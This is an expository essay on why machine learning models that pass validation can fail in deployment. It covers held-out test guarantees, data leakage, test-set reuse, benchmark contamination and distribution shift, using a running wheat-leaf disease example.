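# Machine learning models that pass validation but fail in deployment

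## What a validation score measures and what it assumes

A machine learning model is trained on example inputs paired with the right answers. A training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs mostly match those answers. People usually trust the trained model because it also did well on examples not used in training. Some models pass that test but do badly in use.

Suppose a company builds a model that looks at a photograph of a wheat leaf and reports whether the leaf has rust, a fungal disease. The company tests it on 1,000 photographs kept out of training, and the model gets 950 right. A growers' cooperative buys the model because of that 95% score. Over the first season, an agronomist checks the model's answers on 2,000 photographs that growers took in their own fields and finds 71% of them correct. The company had measured and reported the 95% correctly, but that score was the model's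 accuracy on the held-out photographs, and the cooperative read it as a forecast of accuracy in growers' fields.

### Data, loss and risk

Developers usually divide their labelled examples (here, photographs with the right answer attached) into three parts. They use the training data to set the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, and the validation data to choose between candidate models and settings. They set the test data aside until the end, then use them to score the chosen model. Validation and test data are both held-out data, and a validation score, in the broad sense used here, is a model's measured performance on either of them before deployment.

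Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, trace what may be the first use of held-out test data to 1,800 handwritten characters that researchers at Bell Labs gathered from 50 people in the late 1950s. Woody Bledsoe used the characters from 40 of the writers to build a character recogniser and those from the other 10 to test it. The recogniser got about 60% of the characters wrong.

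To state what such a test measures, one needs a loss, which is a number for how bad a single prediction is. The simplest choice is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. One also needs a distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different inputs and labels turn up in a given setting. For a model f, the population risk is the average loss over the whole distribution:

R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

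where X is a random input and Y its correct label. The empirical risk is the average loss over the n examples that somebody actually has:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The leaf model's empirical risk on the held-out photographs was 0.05. The quantity of interest is its population risk, which nobody can compute because nobody knows the data distribution. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) starts from this difficulty: generalisation depends on data that no one has, so one can only estimate it or find a stand-in for it.

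The generalisation gap is the population risk minus the empirical risk on the training data. A good model needs both a small gap and a low training error. Hardt and Recht point out that a model that returns the same answer to every input generalises perfectly but is almost always useless.

"Generalisation" also has two meanings that are easily confused. In textbooks, it means performing well on new inputs from the same source as the training data. The other meaning is performing well in deployment, when the model is used on real inputs after testing. The cooperative wanted the second kind, good performance on growers' photographs. The definitions above cover this only if those photographs have the same distribution as the training data.

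### The failure that held-out data catches

A program that stores every training photograph with its label, and looks up the label when given the same photograph again, makes no mistakes on the training data but can only guess at a new photograph. *Generalization in Classification*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses this example to explain why high accuracy on training data doesn't by itself show that a model will work on new inputs. Real models seldom memorise so crudely, but many overfit, meaning that they learn accidental features of their training examples along with the real pattern and then do worse on new inputs from the same source.

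Held-out data detects overfitting very well. If the leaf model had only memorised its training photographs, it would have scored near 50% on the 1,000 held-out photographs (supposing half the leaves were rusty), and the company would have seen the problem before selling anything. But the model had learned something that carried over to new photographs from the company's own collection, and the test correctly showed this. A developer who responds to the bad season by looking for a gap between training and test accuracy will therefore find nothing wrong.

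### The guarantee

The held-out test has a theorem behind it, and the theorem is strong. Fix a model and draw n test examples independently from one distribution. With the zero-one loss each example contributes a 0 or a 1, and the long-run average of those numbers is the population risk. Estimating the risk is then the same job as estimating the bias of a coin from n tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, bounds the chance that the average of n such numbers strays far from its expected value:

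P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Call the acceptable chance of a misleading test δ. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin of error:

t = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Nagarajan (2021) states the held-out guarantee with this same margin in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) notes that any two of the confidence, the sample size and the precision determine the third. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. With 1,000 examples, the margin is √(3.69/2,000), or about 4.3 percentage points. With 10,000, it is about 1.4 points. Because of the square root, a margin ten times narrower requires a hundred times as many examples.

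The 95% confidence level means that if the company repeated its test many times, each with 1,000 new photographs from the same source, on average at least 95 scores in 100 would fall within 4.3 points of the model's true accuracy on that source. The margin is cautious because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible error rate. For a model whose true accuracy is about 95%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin about a third as wide.

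The formula does not refer to the model, so the margin is the same whether the model has ten parameters or a trillion, and however well its developer understands it. This is why the held-out test has stayed in use through every change in model design. It is also why the test explains very little. Nagarajan points out that the held-out bound is about as tight as a bound can be, yet does not explain why a model performs well on data it has not seen.

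Hoeffding's inequality does not justify using the training examples in place of held-out data, because it applies to a model fixed before anyone draws the data. For each fixed model, only a small share of possible datasets give a misleading score, but those datasets can differ from model to model. Training picks the model after seeing the data, and picks it for doing well on them. So, as Nagarajan shows, the inequality leaves open the possibility that every training set is misleading for the particular model trained on it, as happens with the memoriser. Learning theorists can repair the argument by bounding the error of every model in a class at once, but they then need the class to be simple in some precise sense, and for large neural networks the resulting bounds are mostly too loose to use.

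The other condition, independent draws from one distribution, is easy to break. Bledsoe's ten test writers supplied 36 characters each, 360 in all. If all 360 were independent draws, the margin on his error rate would be about 7 points. But someone with a cramped hand writes all 36 characters that way, so they are not independent. If he wanted to know how the recogniser would do on new people, the independent draws were the ten writers, and for n = 10 the formula gives a margin of 43 points. That is a worst case, and the true margin was probably smaller, but the number of examples in a dataset can badly overstate the amount of evidence in it.

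A developer can satisfy the "one distribution" assumption by shuffling the data, but shuffling doesn't make the data resemble what later users will feed in. Hardt and Recht recount how NIST, the American standards agency, once issued handwritten digits with training examples from Census Bureau employees and test examples from high school students. The makers of MNIST, the famous benchmark drawn from this collection, mixed the two groups before splitting them again. The resulting training and test sets match, and the guarantee applies to that mixture of employees' and students' handwriting.

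*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a held-out score as a kind of contract. The contract covers a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. It does not cover single predictions, subgroups of inputs, or data from anywhere else. Hardt and Recht similarly write that generalisation in this sense is about "more data from the same source".

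### From "it scored well" to "it will work"

In the wheat example, if the company's 1,000 photographs were independent draws, and so were the agronomist's 2,000, bad luck in the two samples can account for perhaps 7 of the missing 24 points. The theorem is sound, so the rest of the shortfall must come from a false assumption, either one of the theorem's own or one the cooperative added when it based the purchase on the score. The argument that a good score means a model will work has five premises.

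1. The test examples did not influence the model or the choice of model. If they did, the score partly reflects how well the developer fitted the test, and it will tend to run high.
2. The test examples are independent draws from the distribution that the model meets in deployment. If they come from elsewhere, the score may be a perfectly good estimate of performance in a place where nobody is using the model.
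3. The target, the system and the conditions in the test are the ones in actual use. If any of them differs, the score belongs to another task or another product.
4. There are enough test examples to reveal the failures that matter. If there are too few, a rare and costly kind of error may never turn up in the test, however good the average looks.
5. Whoever relies on the score can confirm the first four premises. If they cannot, they have only the word of whoever reported it.

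The invented case could have gone wrong at any of these points. Perhaps the company tried 300 versions of the model and kept the one that did best on the same 1,000 photographs. Those photographs would then no longer be a fresh sample, meaning labelled examples that have influenced neither the model nor the choice of it. Perhaps the company's photographs came from a research station in June and the growers took theirs at dusk in September, which would be a distribution shift. The labels might have recorded whether an expert saw rust in the picture, when the growers needed to know whether to spray. The phone app might have shrunk each image before passing it to the model. A new strain of rust might have appeared in only four of the 1,000 photographs. The cooperative had seen only a brochure with a number on it, so it could not find out which of these had happened.

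The closest published parallel to this list is in Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025). *The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats a test score as a measurement and asks what assumptions are needed to infer anything from it. It gives three conditions that together are sufficient for inferring expected error from a score: the evaluation data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. The paper adds that weaker conditions are sometimes enough. For instance, the test data can have some influence on the model if a wider margin is allowed, and time series can meet a weaker condition than independent draws. Further inferences need more support. Applying a score to other data requires evidence that performance holds up when the data change. Treating it as a score on the real task requires an argument that the labels, data and metric represent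 that task. Acting on it requires reason to think that the decision rule serves its purpose and does no wider harm.

On their account, the cooperative made several inferences and had support, at best, for the first. Such gaps are common. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of the benchmarks that researchers use to score language models, found that only 53.4% came with any justification for treating them as a valid measure of an important phenomenon. The rest gave no argument for the third premise. The premise may still be true for them, but a buyer has no way to tell whether it is.

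The premises also differ in how one could check them. A developer who kept good records can establish whether test data influenced the model. It is harder to establish whether the test data match deployment, because the deployment inputs do not exist yet. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that the assumption of independent draws from one distribution is not directly testable, and they treat it as a guide to collecting data. How many examples are enough depends on which failures matter, and the user may know that better than the developer.

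The fifth premise is that people outside the company can confirm that the model works. If they can't, the model may still work well, and users may be lucky or right to trust it, but they lack the evidence that the score seemed to provide. Tan and colleagues call the checking "auditing" when the checker has the training data, and "certification" when the checker does not and the two sides distrust each other. Outsiders are usually in the second position with closed models, whose owners withhold the parameters, the training data or both. Even the first premise is weaker for outsiders when a model trains on large parts of the internet. As the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* observes, evaluators no longer know what data such a model saw before they tested it.

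The argument for expecting the score to hold needs all five premises, so a single false one removes the reason to expect it. Another 10,000 photographs from the research station would have narrowed the company's margin of error but left the cooperative no better informed about how the model would perform in September. A false premise does not prove that a model will fail, however. Growers' photographs might have turned out easier for the model than the company's, and then the shift would have raised the accuracy.

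## Test data that is no longer fresh

The first premise is that the test examples influenced neither the model nor the choice of model. It can fail in three ways. Leakage occurs when the way a developer prepares the data lets information about the test labels into training. Contamination occurs when the training data contains test items or close copies of them. Reuse occurs when a developer scores many models on one test set and uses the scores to decide what to build or keep.

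### Leakage

Suppose the wheat company starts with 5,000 measurements of colour and texture for each photograph and wants to keep the 50 that best predict rust. An analyst picks the 50 using all the photographs, and only then sets 1,000 photographs aside for testing. Some of the 50 will have been picked because they happen to correlate with rust in the test photographs. The test labels have therefore helped to shape the model, even though the analyst never trains it on a test photograph.

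Leakage can also occur when the inputs reveal the answer. If the company's records list the fungicide that staff later sprayed on each plant, a model given those records can learn that sprayed plants had rust. It will score very well on held-out plants from the same records but be useless to a grower who has not yet decided whether to spray.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) found 17 fields in which researchers had reported leakage, affecting 294 papers. Their later count, in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, reached 30 disciplines and about 650 papers. These counts include only papers in which someone looked for leakage and found it, so they don't show what share of papers have leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan think 650 is a vast underestimate, because systematic searches in many fields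 find leakage in most of the studies sampled. Most of the 30 disciplines are medical, and they suspect this is because medical studies are checked more closely.

### How reuse misleads

Reusing a test set can mislead even when every step looks reasonable. For example, 400 "models" might each answer a test set of 10,000 yes/no questions by tossing a coin. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, but luck typically moves a score by about half a percentage point, so nearly all the scores fall between 49% and 51%.

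Reversing all the answers of each guesser that scored below 50% turns a score of 49.6% into 50.4%, for example, and raises the average of the 400 to about 50.4%. If the guessers then vote on every question, the right answer leads by about 3 votes on average, with random swings of about 20 votes. This small lead makes the majority right on about 56% of the questions. On new questions the majority is right 50% of the time, because the reversals reflect only each guesser's luck on this test.

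The vote's score is off by more than four times the 1.4-point margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for 10,000 examples. The number of models doesn't explain an error this large. A developer who fixes 400 models in advance can allow for testing them all by dividing the acceptable chance of error, δ, by 400, which widens the margin to only 2.2 points. Even a million models would widen it to only 3.0, because the number of models enters the formula through a logarithm. The individual guessers stay within the 2.2-point margin, but this allowance doesn't cover the majority vote, which is a 401st model built from the scores of the first 400 and so was not fixed in advance.

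Statisticians call this kind of analysis adaptive: what the analyst asks next depends on earlier answers from the same data. Its cost grows much faster. With k guessers and n questions, and k well below n, the vote's false advantage is roughly

√(k/n) / π

which gives 6.4 points for 400 guessers. With 10,000 guessers, where the approximation starts to fail, the same recipe would score about 79%.

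Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated a more realistic case. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes, and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could truly beat 50%. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined 500 of the strongest into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the held-out set. Cross-validation, in which examples take turns in the training and test roles, would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and to score the classifier.

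### A reusable test set and its limit

The same paper proposes a remedy called Thresholdout, a program through which the analyst queries the held-out data. The analyst submits a question, such as how accurate a new model is, and the program computes the answer on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two answers differ by less than a small threshold with some random noise added, the program returns the training figure, and the analyst learns only that the held-out data roughly agree. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out figure with noise added. It stops answering questions after it has returned a fixed number of these held-out figures.

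The noise makes the answers depend very little on any single held-out example, a property called differential privacy. The analyst therefore learns too little about those examples to fit a model to them. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout reported an accuracy close to the true 50%. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. The number of questions the method can answer grows exponentially with n, the number of held-out examples, as long as the analyst overfits on no more than roughly n² of them.

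That budget is hard to avoid. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no computationally efficient method holding n examples can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptively chosen questions about the population the examples came from. The proof relies on a standard assumption in cryptography, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to the order of n², which is about what efficient methods with added noise can achieve. When the questions are fixed in advance, plain averages can accurately answer exponentially many.

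The proof constructs a hostile analyst who knows the population but not which n examples the method holds. The analyst chooses questions using a fingerprinting code, which was designed to trace a pirated film back to the customers who copied it. Each accurate answer reveals a little about which examples the method holds. The analyst also encrypts the questions so that the method can interpret them only for its own examples. After about n² questions, the analyst has identified nearly the whole sample and can ask a question whose answer on the sample is far from the answer on the population.

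This argument only works if the data has enough attributes. With d yes/no attributes there are only 2^d possible examples, and a sample much larger than that closely matches the population. Steinke and Ullman show that when the number of attributes is on the order of n², the limit holds even for methods with unlimited computing time.

According to *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization* (Nissim, Smith and colleagues, 2018), about k/ε² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to keep the answers to k adaptively chosen questions within ε of the truth when the method reports plain averages. Adding noise to the averages reduces this to about √k/ε². The paper proves that reducing it further would take a fundamentally different kind of analysis from the one behind all existing general methods.

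These worst-case results rule out any efficient method that protects a test set from every possible analyst for an unlimited number of questions. They don't show that ordinary developers behave like the hostile analyst. In 2019, two large studies tested whether years of reuse had made real test sets less reliable.

### What reuse did to real benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets for almost ten years, one from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the other from CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They drew on the original sources, chose ImageNet candidates uploaded around the same time as the originals, and gave labellers the original instructions.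 Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 one. The best ImageNet model scored 72.2%, down from 82.9% on the original test set.

They split such a drop into three parts: the effect of having adapted models to the old test images, the effect of any difference between the old and new distributions, and chance. Chance could account for only about one point on 10,000 images. To separate the other two they compared models of different ages. If reuse were to blame, the newest models, which came after the most tuning, should have lost the most. But on ImageNet the results lay close to the line

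new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

so every point gained on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. AlexNet, one of the oldest neural networks in the comparison, lost 12.5 points on ImageNet against 10.7 for the best model, and the rankings hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate images.

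Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later explained most of the ImageNet drop in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). The new test set was supposed to match the old one on selection frequency, the share of human labellers who agree that an image shows the named object. Estimates from a limited number of labellers are noisy, and this noise biased the matching. After they measured selection frequency again and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained.

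So reuse seems to have done little harm to ImageNet as a way of ranking models. But 83% would still have been off by more than ten percentage points as a forecast for newly gathered photographs.

The second study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019), used data from 120 machine learning competitions hosted on the website Kaggle. Entrants could submit repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the held-out data, while a separate part, used only once, decided the final ranking. The study compared the rankings from the two parts and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

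The coin-tossing example suggests why. When a developer mostly compares finished models and keeps the better ones, the inflation in the test score grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of models compared. The severe inflation in the example came from using test scores to build a model. Kaggle's entrants also had a reason to be careful, because they knew that the final ranking would use other data. A company that privately tries many variants on a public leaderboard and publishes only the best score lacks that reason. I therefore take the 2019 results as good evidence about image benchmarks and competitions of that period, but weaker evidence about tests whose scores companies use to sell products.

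### Contamination of a coding benchmark

Those studies covered models trained on fixed datasets. A large language model trains on much of the public internet, which may include the test questions and their answers.

SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability released in August 2024, shows what can happen when test data is no longer fresh. It has 500 problems taken from 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, the model receives a description of a bug and the project's code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. Passing them doesn't mean that the project's maintainers would accept the code. AI companies widely used the benchmark when announcing new models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and gave two reasons.

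One was broken problems. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct repairs because they required a function name that the description never mentioned. OpenAI chose the 138 for their difficulty, so the percentage doesn't apply to the other 362. But a capable model without inside knowledge would probably fail the faulty problems, which number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. This implies a ceiling of about 84%, close to the best published score at the time, 80.9%.

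The other reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task.

Contamination and flawed tests make each other worse. When a test requires a name that the task description doesn't give, it is nearly impossible to pass from the description alone, but easy for a model that has seen the fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning mentioned an unstated parameter and roughly which software release had introduced it. This is good evidence that contamination helped on particular problems, but it doesn't show how many points of any model's score came from contamination.

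OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which its checks had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Scores on the public part of that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Those models found the answers during the test, so cleaning the training data would not have helped. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI deletes all project history later than the bug report when it runs that benchmark.

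### An audit that found no inflation

Someone without access to the training data can look for contamination by rewording the test. If a model does better on the published wording than on a rewrite with the same numbers and answer, it may have memorised the published version. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) ran such an audit and registered the rules before giving any audited model a question.

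They sampled 200 questions each from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and wrote two rewordings of each question. Rewording can accidentally make a question harder, so they also wrote 100 unpublished problems and measured how much rewording changed accuracy on those. They would claim inflation only if the intervals for two quantities both excluded zero: the model's advantage on the published wording, and what remained of that advantage after subtracting the gap on the unpublished problems and allowing two points for any mismatch between the two sets.

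None of the ten pairings of five open models with two benchmarks met the rule. The estimated advantages ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points. Some models reached the length limit before finishing their arithmetic answers, but rerunning them with a longer limit did not change the result.

The audit would probably have produced this null result even if a model had gained ten points from the published wording. When Opoku and Banahene planted artificial advantages in their data, the rule flagged a ten-point advantage in only 5% of simulated audits on GSM8K and 11% on ARC. Used alone, the first interval catches a ten-point advantage at least 95% of the time, but it can't distinguish memorised wording from harder rewrites. Its upper end was about 5 points or less for four of the ten pairings and no more than 21 points for any.

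In a second experiment, the researchers deliberately trained four small models on 100 GSM8K questions from the audit, repeating the training four times for each model. Compared with questions they had left out, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewrites that the models had never seen. An audit that compares the two would detect only the 6-point difference, missing an estimated 76% of the effect, with an interval from 50% to 113%. One model gained 18 points on the leaked questions and slightly more on the rewrites, so the difference measured by the audit would have had the wrong sign. On ARC, where the rewrites kept the answer options word for word, a 49-point gain produced no visible advantage for the leaked wording over the rewrites.

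The null result therefore puts a rough limit on how much these five models gained from the exact wording of the questions. Their training data may still have contained the questions. The result also can't be extended to larger or closed models, since the audited ones had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The share that the audit misses could also differ in ordinary training, where a leak is usually less concentrated.

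Writing entirely new questions can catch more. Opoku and Banahene cite GSM1k, a set of new arithmetic problems matched to GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some families of models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while others showed almost no drop. A lower score may still be due to the new questions being harder, a doubt that Recht and colleagues also faced with ImageNet.

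## Deployment data that differs from the test data

Even a fresh test set can come from a different source than the deployment data, and then the second premise fails. How much that matters depends on what changed between the two.

### Three kinds of shift

Call an input x and its correct label y. One can split the distribution of labelled examples into two factors in either of two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

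Here P(y | x) is the probability of label y when the input is x.

A covariate shift changes P(x), the distribution of the input variables (covariates), but not P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input. For example, growers who photograph leaves at dusk send in darker pictures, but whether a given picture shows rust doesn't depend on who took it.

A label shift changes how common each class is, P(y), but not how the inputs within each class are distributed, P(x | y). For example, rust may be three times as common after a wet spring, but the appearance of rusty leaves and healthy leaves does not change.

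Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), so the same input should get a different prediction than before. When surgeons get better at a heart operation, a patient today has a better chance of surviving than a patient with the same record had ten years ago. A model trained on the old records will overstate the risk.

### Label shift and false alarms

Under label shift, the frequency of each class changes, but the inputs within each class look the same as before. This can make a detector's alarms nearly useless without changing its accuracy.

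Take a detector with 90% sensitivity, meaning that it raises an alarm on 90% of positive cases, and 90% specificity, meaning that it stays silent on 90% of negative ones. Its developer tests it on a set in which half the cases are positive. In deployment, 2% are. For every 1,000 cases the results are:

| | Half positive | 2% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 450 | 18 |
| False alarms | 50 | 98 |
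| Missed positives | 50 | 2 |
| Correct silences | 450 | 882 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 90% | 16% |

The last row is the positive predictive value. If π is the prevalence, the share of cases that are positive, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

When positives are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones even if the false-alarm rate is small, because there are so many negatives. Negative predictions, however, become more reliable, with 10% wrong in the test but only 0.2% in deployment.

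Accuracy stays at 90% only because sensitivity and specificity are equal. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity would also be 90% accurate on the balanced test, but only about 85% accurate in deployment. A program that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate in deployment.

If the user knows that the change is a pure label shift, the damage is easy to predict. The detector should raise an alarm on a share 0.1 + 0.8π of cases, where π is the proportion of cases that are positive. A user who sees alarms on 11.6% of cases can solve for π and get 2%, without labelling anything.

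An alarm rate of 11.6% leads to different conclusions under a covariate shift, where P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose the only recorded input is whether the alarm went off. Then 90% of alarms are still correct, and about 19% of all cases are positive. The same unlabelled data could therefore mean that 16% or 90% of alarms are correct, depending on which shift the user assumes, and the data can't show which assumption is right. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for a model's error rate. In its example, the inputs follow a mixture of two bell curves, and any method that correctly estimates the error under one of these shifts gets it wrong under the other.

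### A bound with one unknown term

The standard theoretical account of how much a shift can cost comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the place where the labelled data come from the source, and the place where the model will work the target. For any model h in a class H of possible models, and leaving out a small allowance for sampling error,

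target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d(source, target) + λ

The distance d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate d, because checking whether two models disagree requires no labels. In practice, researchers approximate d by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The worse the classifier does, the closer the two distributions are.

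The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single model in H achieves, and h* denotes the model that achieves it. The proof of the bound has three steps.

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree.
2. Their rate of disagreement on the target is at most ½ d higher than on the source.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree no more often than their two source errors combined.

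Adding these up gives the source error of h, ½ d, and the two errors of h*, which together are λ.

Suppose the leaf model has a source error of 5% and ½ d is 10%. The growers can then expect an error of at most 19% if λ is 4%, but if λ is 50%, the bound rises to 65% and is almost useless. λ includes an error rate on the growers' photographs, so measuring it requires labels for those photographs, and anyone who had the labels could use them to score the model directly.

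The bound is therefore most useful when there are grounds for believing that λ is small. That belief is reasonable for a spam filter trained on many users' email, because users generally agree on what counts as spam even though each receives different messages. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, tightened the rest of the bound by using a different training objective, which makes the separate source-error term unnecessary and leaves λ, a distance and a small constant. Stavropoulos notes that λ still can't generally be estimated without test labels.

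### Two worlds with the same data

No method can get around λ in every case by making better use of the unlabelled data, as the following argument shows.

1. Suppose that growers took 40% of their photographs at dusk, and that the company took none of its own then. The growers' other photographs resemble the company's, and the model gets 95% of them right.
2. In world A, the model is right about every dusk photograph. Its accuracy for the growers is 97%.
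3. In world B, it is wrong about every dusk photograph. Its accuracy is 57%.
4. The model, the company's labelled photographs and the growers' unlabelled photographs are identical in the two worlds. Only the true labels of the dusk photographs differ, and nobody has those.
5. A procedure that works from the model and these data must give the same estimate in both worlds. The true accuracies are 40 points apart, so in at least one world the estimate is off by 20 points or more.

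Assuming a covariate shift doesn't help. The assumption is that P(y | x) is the same in both collections, and both worlds satisfy it because the company's collection contains no dusk photographs. Garg and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which every input that can occur in deployment can also occur in the source. This formally excludes the two worlds, but the company's source could include dusk photographs with a probability of one in a million, and a test of 1,000 photographs would still almost certainly contain none. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

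Checking for differences in the inputs, such as the growers' darker pictures, would not always warn the company that its model will fail. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the inputs are points on a line, with odd-numbered points in the source and even-numbered points in the target. The models in H are thresholds, which answer 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. With a thousand points of each kind, ½ d is only 0.001, because any stretch of the line holds almost equal numbers of both. Suppose every source point is labelled 0. The target points could all be 0 or all be 1, and the learner, which has no target labels, gets the same data in both cases. Whatever model it returns, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. If the target labels are all 1, λ is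 0.999, but the learner cannot detect this from its data.

They conclude that neither a small distance nor a small λ is enough alone, even if covariate shift is also assumed. Both together are enough, and assuming covariate shift then adds nothing.

The same paper warns against a popular remedy, giving more weight to the training examples that most resemble the deployment inputs. It describes two tasks that look alike to the learner. Reweighting cuts the deployment error from 100% to nearly zero in one task and raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other.

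These theorems concern learning a good model. Garg and colleagues extended the argument to estimating the accuracy of an existing model, which is what the cooperative needed. They proved that one can determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions about the shift are strong enough to determine the target labels' probabilities completely. This is because, if a procedure worked for every classifier, one could apply it to two classifiers that differ only on dusk photographs, see which was more accurate, and so learn how to label those photographs.

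World B, in which the leaf model gets every dusk photograph wrong, is unlikely. But the theorems show that any estimate of deployment accuracy made without deployment labels depends on an assumption about the shift. Whether ordinary shifts satisfy a convenient assumption is an empirical question.

### Regularities in real shifts

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested whether other shifts produce straight lines like the one Recht and colleagues found for ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from its training distribution and on data from a different distribution. They plotted one accuracy against the other, rescaled both axes to stretch out values near 0% and 100%, and used R² to measure how well a straight line fitted the points, with 1 meaning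 a perfect fit.

For 219 ImageNet models, the linear fit between performance on the held-out data and performance on the rebuilt test set had an R² of 0.996. For 162 models that classify satellite images, tested on images from later years and on the region where they did worst, it was 0.984. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data changed its performance on both sets, but the model stayed close to the line. The relationship is much closer than theory requires, and it gives developers good reason to expect that the model that does better on held-out data will also do better after many kinds of shift.

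The lines relating models' accuracy on the test data to their accuracy in the new setting lie away from the diagonal where the two would be equal. Finding a line's position requires labelled data from the new setting, so test accuracy alone can't be used to predict how accurate a model will be there.

The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data does not always hold. Miller and colleagues tested models that detect breast cancer in images of tissue samples on slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Hospitals differ in how they stain and scan tissue. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Much of this spread remained after averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Accuracy on the familiar hospitals was therefore nearly useless for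 choosing among those models for the new hospital. Adding random noise to small photographs also broke the linear relationship. For wildlife photographs from new camera traps, the relationship was much weaker among models trained from scratch (R² of 0.536) than among those that started from an ImageNet model (0.881).

Other methods estimate accuracy in the new setting directly from unlabelled inputs. Garg and colleagues proposed a method that uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. The leaf company's model is 95% accurate on held-out photographs, so the company would find the level that the model's confidence exceeds on 95% of them. If the model's confidence exceeded the same level on 74% of the growers' photographs, its estimated accuracy for the growers would be 74%. In tests on image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate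 as those of earlier methods. The method would still give the same estimate in worlds A and B, and Garg and colleagues state that it must fail for some shifts.

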